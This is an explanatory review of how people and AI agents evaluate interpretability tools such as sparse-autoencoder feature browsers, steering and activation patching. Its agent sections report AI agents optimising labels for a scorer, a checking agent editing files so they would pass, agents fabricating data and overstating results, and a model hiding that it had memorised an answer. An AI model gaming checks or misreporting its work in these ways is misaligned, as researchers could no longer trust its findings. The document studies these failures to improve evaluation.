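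The sessions lasted 34 minutes on average, and participants got 53% of the positions right, compared with 20% for guessing. Each person produced about 1,650 interactions. The researchers discarded about half of these, mostly cases where the cursor rested on a dot for less than a tenth of a second.

People who had read about size explored a narrower range of heights at any one time. Their average coverage score was 0.22, compared with 0.10 for the others (a higher score means a narrower range). For weight, the scores were 0.21 and 0.08. The researchers had predicted both differences, but other metrics showed no discernible difference. Each person had 74 series of scores, and the paper discusses selected examples, so forking paths are a concern here too. Wall and colleagues say that ten people are too few for a strong comparison between groups.

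Even if the difference is real, the bias may not be an error. Someone who has just read that centres are the largest players, and then looks for centres among the tallest, is using the information sensibly. The study suggests that the metrics can detect where instructions have directed people's attention. Researchers would need to compare accuracy to show that this attention did any harm.

The researchers also left out a lasso for labelling several players at once, because the metrics needed a separate click for each player, and participants found this frustrating. Wall and colleagues note that opening a document counts as one interaction, however long the person spends on it. Most of the work in a feature browser is reading, so a click log would capture little of it.

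### Showing people their own clicks

Perhaps users can distinguish focus from bias even if a program can't. Wall, Narechania and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Left, Right, and Gender* by showing people "interaction traces", a display of what they had looked at so far.

Participants chose ten of 180 fictitious politicians for a committee to review public opinion on a Georgia law banning abortion after six weeks. They also chose ten films to represent a collection of 180. The traces of their interactions came in two versions. In the live version, each dot in a scatterplot grew darker the more often the user visited it, and a side panel compared the user's interactions with the whole dataset. For example, the panel might show that half of the user's interactions had been with women, who made up a third of the politicians. The other version was a summary that appeared after the user had picked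 ten politicians or films.

The group began with three small laboratory studies, of 6, 24 and 24 people. In the second, people who saw traces tended to choose committees whose gender balance was closer to that of the dataset, but this did not happen again in the third. Still, one participant in the third study who had chosen ten Democrats changed her committee to six Democrats and four Republicans after seeing the traces. She explained, "I forgot I had only filtered by Democrats."

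The main experiment took place online. The researchers analysed 50 people in four groups, which saw the live traces, the summary, both, or neither before finalising their choices:

| Did people who saw traces... | Politicians | Films |
|---|---|---|
| revise their choices more, if they saw the summary first? | Yes | No |
| make final choices closer to the mix in the dataset? | No | Not measured |
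| express less surprise about attributes they had focused on? | Some evidence | Weaker evidence |

People who saw traces also interacted more with the data, but they used the live side panel only one to three times per task on average.

The experiment had 11 to 14 people in each group, so it could have missed anything but a large effect. The lack of an effect on final choices is also hard to interpret, because a lopsided committee was not necessarily a mistake. One participant, for example, wanted mostly women because of the subject. Wall and colleagues speculate that traces made people more aware of their unconscious preferences but strengthened their conscious ones. A task with right answers would better test whether traces prevent errors.

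Still, the forgotten filter was a real mistake, and users of a feature browser could easily make it. Someone might hide features that are active on more than 1% of tokens, forget the filter, and conclude an hour later that the model has no general feature for politeness. Keeping the active filters and the number of hidden features on the screen would take very little effort.

### Trusting the charts

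People have expectations about tools as well as data. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists using two popular ways of explaining a model, generalised additive models (GAMs) and SHAP. A GAM adds up a separate curve for each input, so charts of the curves show how the model works. SHAP takes an existing model and divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

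Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted six problems. For one, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike at 38. Only four people questioned this. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense.

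Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted. This average overstates how well they spotted problems in the data, because most people got credit for two of the six by recognising that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today and that 20 misclassified people are too few to show how to improve a model. The other four problems were oddities in the data itself, and participants noticed those on 11 of 44 occasions (25%). Yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

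Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident in the explanations, no more likely to express suspicion, and just as willing to deploy the model. Of all respondents, about two-thirds rated the model ready for deployment, although fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the score on any of the charts meant.

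More experienced people read the charts more accurately and had less confidence in the model. The paper calls the relationship between experience and confidence strong, but the correlation was only −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence.

Users of a feature browser may be better prepared than these data scientists, since many of them study interpretability for a living. But they are also tempted to trust what they see. A feature page with a histogram, a label and a score looks like the result of an analysis, and it seems more trustworthy because thousands of people use the site. Some of the data scientists reasoned this way about SHAP, and one said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

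### Stopping at a good enough answer

Everyone in the 2020 study had a tool, so it could not show whether people would have done better without one. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added that comparison in a preregistered experiment with 119 people who had machine learning experience. All of them answered questions about the same census data and very similar models. One group had no ready-made explanations, two had static charts from a GAM or from SHAP, and two had interactive tools from Microsoft and Google.

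People with static charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as people without them and gave answers that were 17% less accurate.

Kaur and colleagues explain this by satisficing, or accepting the first option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. They illustrate it with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Suppose it predicts that a 37-year-old in first class survived, and someone asks which change would reverse the prediction. Raising the passenger's age to 70 would not, because the first-class ticket outweighs age in the model. But that change sounds right because older passengers were less likely to survive, and a person who stops at the first plausible answer won't find out that it is wrong.

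The difference in time may be partly due to coding, because people without ready-made charts had to find or write code to produce them, which takes time whether or not they learn anything. But that doesn't explain why people with the charts gave worse answers. Perhaps writing the code made the others look harder at the data. In the Xerox team's cost equation, a ready-made chart is purely a saving, but this experiment suggests that some of the work it saves may help people understand the data.

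Interactive tools did not make people think more carefully, although the researchers had expected them to. People using them also settled for inaccurate answers, and they reported more effort and found the tools less usable. Experience did not stop people settling for inaccurate answers either, which fits poorly with the earlier survey, though both findings come from exploratory analyses. Accurate answers tended to go with lower confidence and more scepticism.

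A reader who settles for the first adequate explanation has no reason to keep looking once an automatic label matches the first few examples. The experiment also means that faster sessions alone are not evidence that a feature browser works.

### How long first impressions last

If people stop early, whatever they see first should matter a lot. Experiments on the order in which people see a model's successes and failures have had mixed results. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues in which people who first saw an AI system do well came to rely on it too much and made more mistakes. People who first saw it fail underestimated it. But a 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues found that order did not affect trust across several sessions.

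Pesenti and colleagues ran two larger experiments. In the first, 359 people looked at 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a model had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm or move each box. The model was fictitious, and 60% of its boxes were correct for each of three groups. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for the third.

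People's own placements were about equally accurate in all three groups, covering 75% or 76% of the face on average. Order made a clear difference only when the photograph was difficult and the box was wrong. In those cases, the placements of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped with the wrong box by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Their ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were almost the same as everyone else's.

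In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed the model had been updated in between. The model's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group. The second session was identical for everyone, and the groups agreed with the model at nearly the same rate (61% to 63%). Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations after an update.

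These are the best-controlled results on order, and they suggest that first impressions of a model's reliability are a small problem. They may apply less to first impressions of a feature. A face is either in the box or not, and each photograph is a separate question, whereas an analyst uses all the snippets on a feature page to form one interpretation. The small effect also appeared where the evidence was least clear, and evidence about features is often unclear.

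The direction of that effect suggests an easy experiment. If early errors make people less willing to accept later ones, a browser could first show a few snippets that the label fails to explain, then the strongest examples.

### Remedies

Warning people about bias is the obvious remedy, but it does not work reliably. *Warning, Bias May Occur* quotes Richards Heuer, who wrote the standard book on the psychology of intelligence analysis: "Awareness of the bias, by itself, does not produce a more accurate perception." Other remedies change the tool or the procedure:

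| Remedy | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Courses, videos and reading about bias | Tested | No consistent benefit |
| Training games | Tested | Taught people about bias better, but did little to reduce its effects during analysis |
| Showing people what they have explored | Tested | More exploration, with no clear effect on final choices |
| Making charts interactive | Tested | No gain in accuracy |
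| Stating a belief before seeing the data | Tested | Fewer false discoveries, on everyday topics |
| Comparing rival hypotheses in a table | Tested | Mixed |
| Steering recommendations towards unexplored items | Proposed | |
| Alerting a colleague to one-sided exploration | Proposed | |
| Prompting the user to look for contrary cases | Proposed | |

The tests used material such as census records, politicians and intelligence reports, so even the better results may not carry over to features.

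Of the changes to the tool itself, showing users how much they have covered has the most encouraging record. Besides the experiment with scented widgets, Wall and colleagues cite studies in which people explored more data, or searched more broadly without losing depth. A feature browser could show coverage of the user's own search rather than of the whole dictionary, with a message such as "You have opened 12 of the 340 features that match, all from the first page." The user could then decide whether that focus was deliberate.

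Comparing rival hypotheses addresses confirmation bias more directly, but Wall and colleagues note that it takes time and analysts often skip it. They suggest that a warning from their metrics might encourage analysts to do it, but nobody in these studies tried this. A full table of hypotheses would be excessive for most features and makes more sense for the few that a researcher intends to report.

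Asking researchers to consider contrary cases could provide some of the same benefit in less time. When a researcher types "flattery" as the meaning of a feature, the browser could prompt them for a rival explanation, such as "customer reviews". A language model could then find text that separates the two, such as flattery outside a review and a review without flattery. The researcher would predict which texts activate the feature before seeing the answer. People who like their first explanation could still choose a weak rival, so it might be better to get the rival from a colleague or from the labels of neighbouring features.

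## Testing an interpretation by experiment, by hand or with AI agents

Typing a sentence to see whether it activates a feature is already an experiment. The user can also change the model's internal state or copy a state from one run into another. Most visual analytics tools allow none of these experiments.

### Typing new text

A user can test a claim about what activates a feature by typing new texts, including some that should activate it and similar ones that shouldn't. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who built an AI agent for labelling features, describe a feature that seemed to respond to "video". Sentences about music videos did not activate it, and "recorded evidence" turned out to be a better description.

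Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, combine the two kinds of text in one score. If *A* is the share of matching texts that activate the feature and *B* is the share of near-misses that don't, then:

input score = 2*AB* / (*A* + *B*)

Suppose a feature activates on 9 of 10 texts about sailing, but also on 6 of 10 near-misses about ferries and harbours. Then *A* is 0.9, *B* is 0.4, and the score is 0.55. Someone who tested only the sailing texts would have seen a 90% success rate and stopped testing.

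The near-misses have to fit the interpretation being tested. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a feature for a grammatical pattern should stay active when the words change, while a feature for a particular word need not.

Small typing mistakes, such as a space at the end of a prompt, can also spoil the test by changing which token the model predicts. And users can only test prompts they think of. Liu and colleagues' agent partly addresses this by putting every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. This can find triggers nobody expected, but only those that work with almost no context.

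The result also doesn't show what the feature does once it is active. Liu and colleagues studied features for which they had reliable descriptions of both the text that activates the feature and the words it promotes. For 70.7% of them, the two descriptions did not mean the same thing. A feature might respond to cats and promote "cute" and "lovely", so the labels "cats" and "affection" would each be only partly right.

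### Steering a feature up or down

Steering tests the output side. Changing the strength of one feature changes the model's activation as follows:

new activation = old activation + (new strength − old strength) × *d*

where *d* is the feature's direction. Raising the strength from 2 to 10 adds 8*d* and leaves everything else alone, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. A tool that replaces the whole activation with the SAE's edited version also throws away that unreconstructed part, so the output may change even if the user leaves the strength at 2. Running this "null edit" first shows how much of the effect comes from the replacement.

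The results depend heavily on steering strength. Parkhamchuk and Payne got the best results at around 2 or 3 on their scale, and gibberish at higher values. Gibberish doesn't show what the feature means, because a large enough push in almost any direction will break a model. A fair comparison is to steer the model with a random vector of the same length. The user should also check whether the steered model can still do unrelated tasks.

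Even if intervening on a feature's direction clearly changes the output, this shows only that the direction can influence the output, not that the model uses the feature without the intervention. A failure to change the output isn't conclusive either. If two features each supply enough information for the answer, suppressing one changes nothing, although the model may have been using both.

### Patching one run into another

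Activation patching tests whether a state the model produced affects its output, while the logit lens only reads a state. A model normally converts its activation into scores for the next token after the last layer. The logit lens applies this conversion early, at any layer, to show which tokens the activation is closest to at that point.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with two landmarks and Llama 3.1 70B. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the state at "Tower" in layer 20. This suggests that the model has retrieved information about the location, but a later layer could overwrite that information. The model may also rely on information that never appears among the top words.

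The patch has three steps:

1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt, which the model completes with "Paris", and save its activations.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20, replace the activation at the last piece of "Colosseum" with the one saved from "Tower".

The model now answers "Paris", so the saved state was enough to change the answer in this setting. The lens would have predicted that effect poorly, since its top-ranked output was "France".

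Even if one patch succeeds, the same information may be stored in other places, and layer 20 may not matter for a different pair of landmarks. The patch also moved everything the model had computed at "Tower", so we can't tell which part of the state caused the effect. Researchers normally repeat the patch across layers and positions. With 80 layers and ten tokens, that is 800 patches for this one pair of prompts, and they would then do the same for other pairs. If a patch has no effect, the information may be elsewhere, the prompts may be badly matched, or the tool may be broken.

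Patching one direction instead of the whole activation is more specific, but it can create a route that the model never uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case of this from earlier research, and a toy version needs only two numbers:

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower run | 1 | 0 |
| Colosseum run | 0 | 0 |
| Colosseum run after patching the diagonal | ½ | ½ |

The first number distinguishes the landmarks, but later layers don't use it. Raising the second number would make the model answer "Paris", but it never rises in ordinary runs. A researcher who patches along the diagonal, which mixes the two numbers equally, raises both to ½ and gets "Paris". This result wrongly suggests that the model stores the location along the diagonal. Patching the whole activation would have set the numbers to 1 and 0, and the answer would have stayed "Rome".

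### From a philosophy workshop to a drag of the mouse

PatchLens grew out of a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, none of whom had a background in machine learning research. They learned the logit lens in a programming notebook and then used it on questions of their own. Of the ten who completed the exercise, nine found something suggestive. One student, interested in gender stereotypes, typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably for "copilot".

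The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model in general. That caution was sensible, because a prompt of that length gives several hundred combinations of layer and position, each with its own ranked list of words, and a suggestive word is likely to turn up somewhere. Other students had the same difficulty. They could ask a question and write one prompt, but struggled to design a set of prompts that would answer it. One made so many variants that they could not read all the graphs, and wanted the tool to separate running the technique from managing its results.

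Several students also asked, unprompted, for a way to intervene. One called the logit lens "only a partial view". The workshop was small and drew on one discipline, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

PatchLens shows each prompt as a grid with a row for every token and a column for every layer. Each cell shows the logit lens's top word, and clicking it opens the full ranking. To patch, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto the other's at the same layer, and a third grid appears with the changed cells in colour. The user can read a state, move it and see the result without writing code or switching to a different kind of chart. The tool also offers guided exercises with prompts the author has already tried.

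PatchLens handles the request for interventions well, but the problem of generalising less well. It patches one cell at a time, and Lincroft and colleagues turned down a request for patching several locations because they wanted to keep the idea simple. That is reasonable for teaching, although a trial with 61 people was inconclusive about whether they learned more from PatchLens than from a rival tool. A researcher would still need to run a sweep of many patches, and a person or an AI agent would have to read the results.

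### Agents that choose their own experiments

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools and use the results to decide what to do next. It can run hundreds of patching experiments that would be tedious for a person, so interpretability researchers have tried having agents carry out the whole cycle of forming and testing hypotheses.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 explain six published circuits, which are sets of model components that together carry out a task. In the best-known task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent received 20 prompts for each task and a list of components, mostly attention heads. For each component, it looked at the evidence, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments.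 It could use the logit lens, patching and displays of where a head attends, or write new prompts, and it made about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched the published ones.

The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model explaining a fixed set of results in one go. Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the comparison.

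One problem was that the published answers used to grade the agent were not always right. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but across 150 ordinary texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. If the agent noticed this, it could lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

Claude had also memorised at least one answer. When asked directly, it listed the components of the Mary and John circuit and what each did, without running anything. During the analysis, it never mentioned that it knew the circuit, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes, so a reader of its reports would have had little reason to suspect memorisation.

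To find out how much the memory mattered, the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled copies. Performance hardly changed until more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, then fell sharply. Claude was therefore using the evidence to some extent. But the steady performance below 70% is ambiguous, because Claude may have detected the true pattern through the noise or filled it in from memory.

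Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured the effect of each swap and scored how much more alike heads were within groups than between them. Across five tasks, experts' groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21, the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07, and random groupings scored −0.28 to −0.18. The score doesn't test the description of each group, so a well-formed group can still have the wrong label.

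### Good hypotheses and weak tests

Memorisation is less of a problem when the researchers build the circuits themselves. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small models, each built to implement a short program, such as one that counts how often "x" has appeared so far. The role of each component is therefore known. They had four language models follow a fixed routine of observing a component, forming a hypothesis and testing it by intervention.

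The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed. Their tests were worse. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest experiments, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 93% of its code successfully, but its plans often failed to test the whole claim. (Newer models have since replaced both, and probably make fewer coding errors.)

Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, without the routine. It intervened on the model in only 15 of them. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. It still identified the overall task 77% of the time, as often as the agent with the routine, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent tested its interpretation.

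The data scientists who settled for plausible charts behaved in much the same way. Agents can also assume that a component causes the answer because the answer can be read from it. In a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro described seven of ten components wrongly, often because the logit lens showed something close to the answer there. Claude described eight correctly and two partly correctly.

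### Chasing the score

Agents also work towards whatever score they receive. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave theirs the same kinds of tools a person has on Neuronpedia, and compared its labels for 27 features with those of human experts and of Delphi, a standard program that writes a label from examples in one go:

| | Detection score | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
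| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |

The scores don't establish that the experts understood the features least. One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label for the feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the qualifications in the experts' labels made the scoring model less accurate. They also suggest that untidy features limit how well any label can score. But the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also wrote the agent's and Delphi's labels, so it may have applied labels in its own style more accurately.

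The agent learned to optimize for this scorer. On one feature it tested four theories, then reworded its label 45 times, trying for a 2% improvement, without investigating further. It rarely used steering, which the score did not reward, although about 15% of the features the researchers examined were better described by their effect on the output. It also kept refining bad hypotheses when it should have started over, and it forgot early findings during long sessions. A tool for saving notes and rereading them before the final answer helped it remember.

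Repeated revision can also look better than it is simply because it produces more candidates, any of which may rank first by chance. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an agent revise a label up to four times, testing each version on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the revisions ranked first for 79% of features. But if all five versions were equally good, one of the four revisions would rank first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, a revision ranked first for only 64% of features. Some revisions were clear improvements, such as one that mentioned informal French where the original label mentioned only technology and troubleshooting, but these percentages don't show that such improvements were typical.

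### What a person needs to see

Agents remove some human errors, especially those caused by lack of time. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks interpretability research by rerunning the code, described in *The Story is Not the Science*. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people, and had a human expert check each one with the same list of questions. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, plus 51 that they missed. Most of those 51 involved rerunning the work or trying it in a new setting, which would have added to the average of 2.2 hours that each project already took the experts.

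The checks show how far a written report can drift from the work behind it:

| What the agent's report claimed | What the code or results showed |
|---|---|
| A correlation of 0.66 | It came from the first 20 examples only; the full set gave 0.72 |
| Evidence that "strongly supports" the known circuit | The circuit alone retained −4.2% of the model's performance |
| An important circuit for unanswerable questions | Removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components |
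| Support of +0.13 for a neuron in multilingual tasks | The figure came from the translation task alone |

Only the human expert caught the last of these. In early runs, the checking agent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass. When it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%.

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes similar behaviour in the company's own work in 2025. Agents made up data when a bug blocked them, emphasised the one input in a hundred that worked, and accepted 100% accuracy as a breakthrough when a mistake in the code had caused it. Goodfire has agents work in notebooks, which keep the code, output and commentary together, and has a second agent criticise the result. It also runs several agents on one question and treats agreement between them as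 replication. This replication is weak if the agents are copies of one model, since they may have memorised the same answer.

A person checking an agent needs the code and raw results behind each claim. They also need to see the tests that the agent ran but didn't report, because an agent that tries 16 analyses and reports one can present a chance result as a finding, just as a human can. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible. Agents, like people, should record each prediction before they see the result.

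### Chat or a page of results

People mostly deal with agents by chat, where each new message pushes the earlier ones off the screen. Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, argues that this makes chat a bad place to analyse data. The paper is an argument from older research on memory and perception, and includes no experiment of its own. It puts the main idea in a formula:

overload = max(0, items needed − items visible − items held in memory)

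People can hold about four items in memory. A researcher comparing two explanations of a feature on three tests has eight items to track: the two explanations and six results. If a chat shows one item at a time, the researcher can see one and remember about four, which leaves an overload of about three. A table showing all eight leaves no overload. Reddy predicts that people using chat alone will miss more differences, stick more closely to the first explanation and forget more filters, but has not tested any of this.

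The paper acknowledges one apparent counterexample, a chat-based statistics assistant called StatZ. People reportedly worked faster and more accurately with it than with ordinary menu-driven programs, especially beginners. Reddy attributes this to StatZ guiding people through a known procedure, whereas the paper's argument is mainly about open-ended exploration.

The formula also treats everything visible as if the user had taken it in. The philosophy student with too many graphs could display them all and still not be able to read them all. The user can ask for a comparison of two explanations in chat, but a table is probably better than a transcript for showing it. An agent that has run 800 patches has to choose which results to put in the table, though, and the user needs some way to open the rest.

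## Measuring whether an interpretability tool helps its users

A researcher could easily test whether a table of results works better than a chat by giving one group the table and another the chat, asking both the same questions and comparing their answers. Feature browsers have mostly not been tested this way. SAEfarer's pilot had no comparison tool, and SAE Semantic Explorer had no user study. Visualisation researchers faced the same problem twenty years ago and have since tried several ways of testing whether a tool is useful.

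### From timed tasks to insights

In the traditional method, the timed task, people answer set questions with one tool or another while the researcher records their speed and accuracy. Each question needs a definite answer, so they tend to be simple look-ups. Plaisant (2004), in *The Challenge of Information Visualization Evaluation*, accepted that these experiments are helpful, but wanted other methods that take account of long exploration and the value of possible discoveries.

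In the Scatter/Gather experiment, speed and the number of documents found would not have measured how much people learned about the collection from the overview. For a feature browser, the question "Which feature responds most strongly to this sentence?" is easy to score, but someone who answers it quickly may be no better at explaining the model.

*An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations* (Saraiya, North and Duca, 2005) evaluated tools by counting users' insights instead of asking set questions. Each of 30 participants with biology degrees used one of five programs for exploring gene activity on one of three datasets. After a 15-minute tutorial, they explored the data, thinking aloud, until they felt they would learn nothing more. Every distinct observation about the data counted as an insight. From video, the researchers noted when each insight occurred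 and whether it led to a new hypothesis, and a biologist rated its value from 1 to 5. "Gene A is high in experiment B" would score 1 or 2, while an insight that supported, contradicted or created a hypothesis would score 4 or 5.

This turned up problems that set questions could easily have missed. GeneSpring offered the widest choice of charts, but two of its six users spent 45 minutes trying to learn it and then gave up. A program called HCE did best on one dataset and poorly on the other two, where it rearranged columns whose order mattered. Users could have turned this off, but didn't know that. (Each combination of program and dataset had only two users, so the rankings are rough.)

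Counting insights gives credit for false ones unless somebody checks each insight. Saraiya and colleagues checked and found errors by two people, both using HCE, who may have read the colour scale backwards. The two made these observations after the researchers prompted them to report something, which suggests that people can report findings simply because they were asked to.

The check was also limited because it only looked for misread charts. A person can read a pattern correctly and still be wrong about the biology if the pattern is due to chance, and an expert looking at the same data may not be able to tell. Zgraggen and colleagues used synthetic data, so they knew which relationships were real, and found that over 60% of their participants' insights were false.

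The participants' own sense of progress was only a rough guide to how much they had learned. With one dataset, Spotfire's users estimated that they had gained 73% of the possible insight and TimeSearcher's users 53%, although the two groups' insights were about equal in number and value. Users of the two commercial programs also felt they were still learning after their insight counts had levelled off. Saraiya and colleagues suggest that seeing the same data in several kinds of chart reassured these users that they had missed little.

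### Long-term use and planted answers

Those sessions mostly lasted less than two hours, and the participants used an unfamiliar program on somebody else's data. A biologist, by contrast, may work on one dataset for months. Shneiderman and Plaisant's *Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools* therefore proposed long-term case studies, which document how experts use a tool and whether they achieve their goals. *Using MILC Studies for Evaluation*, a guide from HCIL, the University of Maryland laboratory where both worked, says the measure of success is "the success of the analysts conducting their own work". In these studies, according to Preim and Joshi's *Evaluation of Visualization Systems with Long-term Case Studies* (2020), a few people usually use the system often for at least a couple of weeks, while the researchers collect diaries, logs and interviews.

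A study like this could show whether researchers still open a feature browser in the sixth week, and whether anything they find there ends up in a paper. Like other case studies, it can't show that the tool caused the result, and people who agree to use a tool for weeks are likely to be those who like it. *A Systematic Review on the Practice of Evaluating Visualization* (2013) found that reports on how people work with visualisations are too informal, which makes them hard to compare.

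Contests make results easier to compare by giving every team the same data. *Promoting Insight-Based Evaluation of Visualizations* describes three, from 2003 to 2005, in which teams explored a dataset and reported their insights. The judges still had to decide which insights were good. From 2006, the organisers of the VAST visual analytics contests made judging easier by hiding a fictional plot in invented news reports and other records, so that judges could score how much of the plot each team uncovered.

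Planted ground truth is a known fact built into the data so that judges can mark conclusions right or wrong. Its weakness is that somebody wrote a plot for analysts to find, and a real one may be less tidy. A contest score reflects the team's skill and patience as well as the quality of the tool.

Lam, Bertini and colleagues (2011), in *Empirical Studies in Information Visualization*, sorted evaluations by what the researcher wants to know instead of by method. They ended up with seven scenarios, which are easy to apply to a feature browser:

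| Scenario | Example for a feature browser |
|---|---|
| Work practices | How do researchers choose features now, and where do they get stuck? |
| Data analysis and reasoning | Do people reach correct explanations of a model's behaviour? |
| User performance | How quickly and accurately can people find a given feature? |
| User experience | Do people like the browser and want to keep using it? |
| Communication | Can a reader understand a graph that somebody else has shared? |
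| Collaboration | Can a team divide up a search without repeating work? |
| Algorithms | Does the ranking put relevant features near the top? |

Evaluators can easily study one of these and draw a conclusion about another. SAEfarer's usability score of 79 measures user experience, and people could give the same score to a browser that led them to wrong explanations.

### Why liking and predicting are poor substitutes

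Researchers often use questionnaires and proxy tasks because they are easy to run. In a proxy task, people predict what an AI will do instead of using it for real work. The experiments in which people guessed which photograph would activate a unit were proxy tasks. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such measures predict how well people do with an AI's help.

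Participants saw photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its answers by showing four plates it treated as similar or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers and both kinds of explanation.

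| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to judge meals preferred the ingredient lists, even though they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates. A researcher who ran only the proxy experiment would conclude that the explanations were equally informative and that people preferred the similar plates.

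Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. People predicting the AI's answer have to study the explanation, and they prefer the kind that takes less thought. The explanation is optional when people judge a meal themselves, and the researchers suspect that many accepted the AI's answer because checking the ingredients was too much work.

Explanations also helped less than they first appear to. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers alone and 74% with an explanation as well. Someone who accepted every AI answer would have been right 75% of the time.

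The experiments cover one task, and the preferences come from two separate groups of online workers. However, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The results show that a proxy has to be checked against the real task before anyone relies on it, though not that a proxy always misleads. Nobody seems to have done this check for feature browsers.

A further study gives some reason to doubt insight counts too. Eleven people judged the meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as the people in the proxy experiment had. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations. Most of the 11 were graduate students, so they may just have had different tastes from the online workers. But if Buçinca and colleagues are right, Saraiya's method, which requires people to think aloud, measures users who are more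 careful than they would be on their own.

### What five, twelve or sixty users can show

If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that it affects none of the *n* people in a study is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five users, as in SAEfarer's pilot, a problem that affects one person in five goes unseen 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With 12 users, this falls to 7%, but a problem that affects one person in 20 still goes unseen 54% of the time.

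Comparing two tools takes many more people. The smallest difference in average score that a trial can reliably detect is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*) standard deviations

where *n* is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to detecting a real difference 80% of the time. With 30 people in each group this gives 0.72, and a small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation brings it to about 0.74. A difference that large means that the average person in the better group outscores 77% of the other group. Few changes to an interface are likely to have such an effect.

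The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. A significant difference found in a small trial is also probably an overestimate, because only large observed differences can reach significance with so few people.

### ConceptViz and its twelve users

*ConceptViz* describes a well-designed browser for SAE features, but its evaluation can't show whether the browser helps users. The user types a concept, such as "superhero", and the program compares it with the automatic labels of the features in 26 SAEs, one for each layer of Gemma-2 2B. It then recommends the SAEs with the largest number of close matches. The user picks one and sees its 16,384 features on a UMAP map, arranged by the meaning of their labels, not their directions. The user can then open a feature, test it on new text and use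 it to steer the model.

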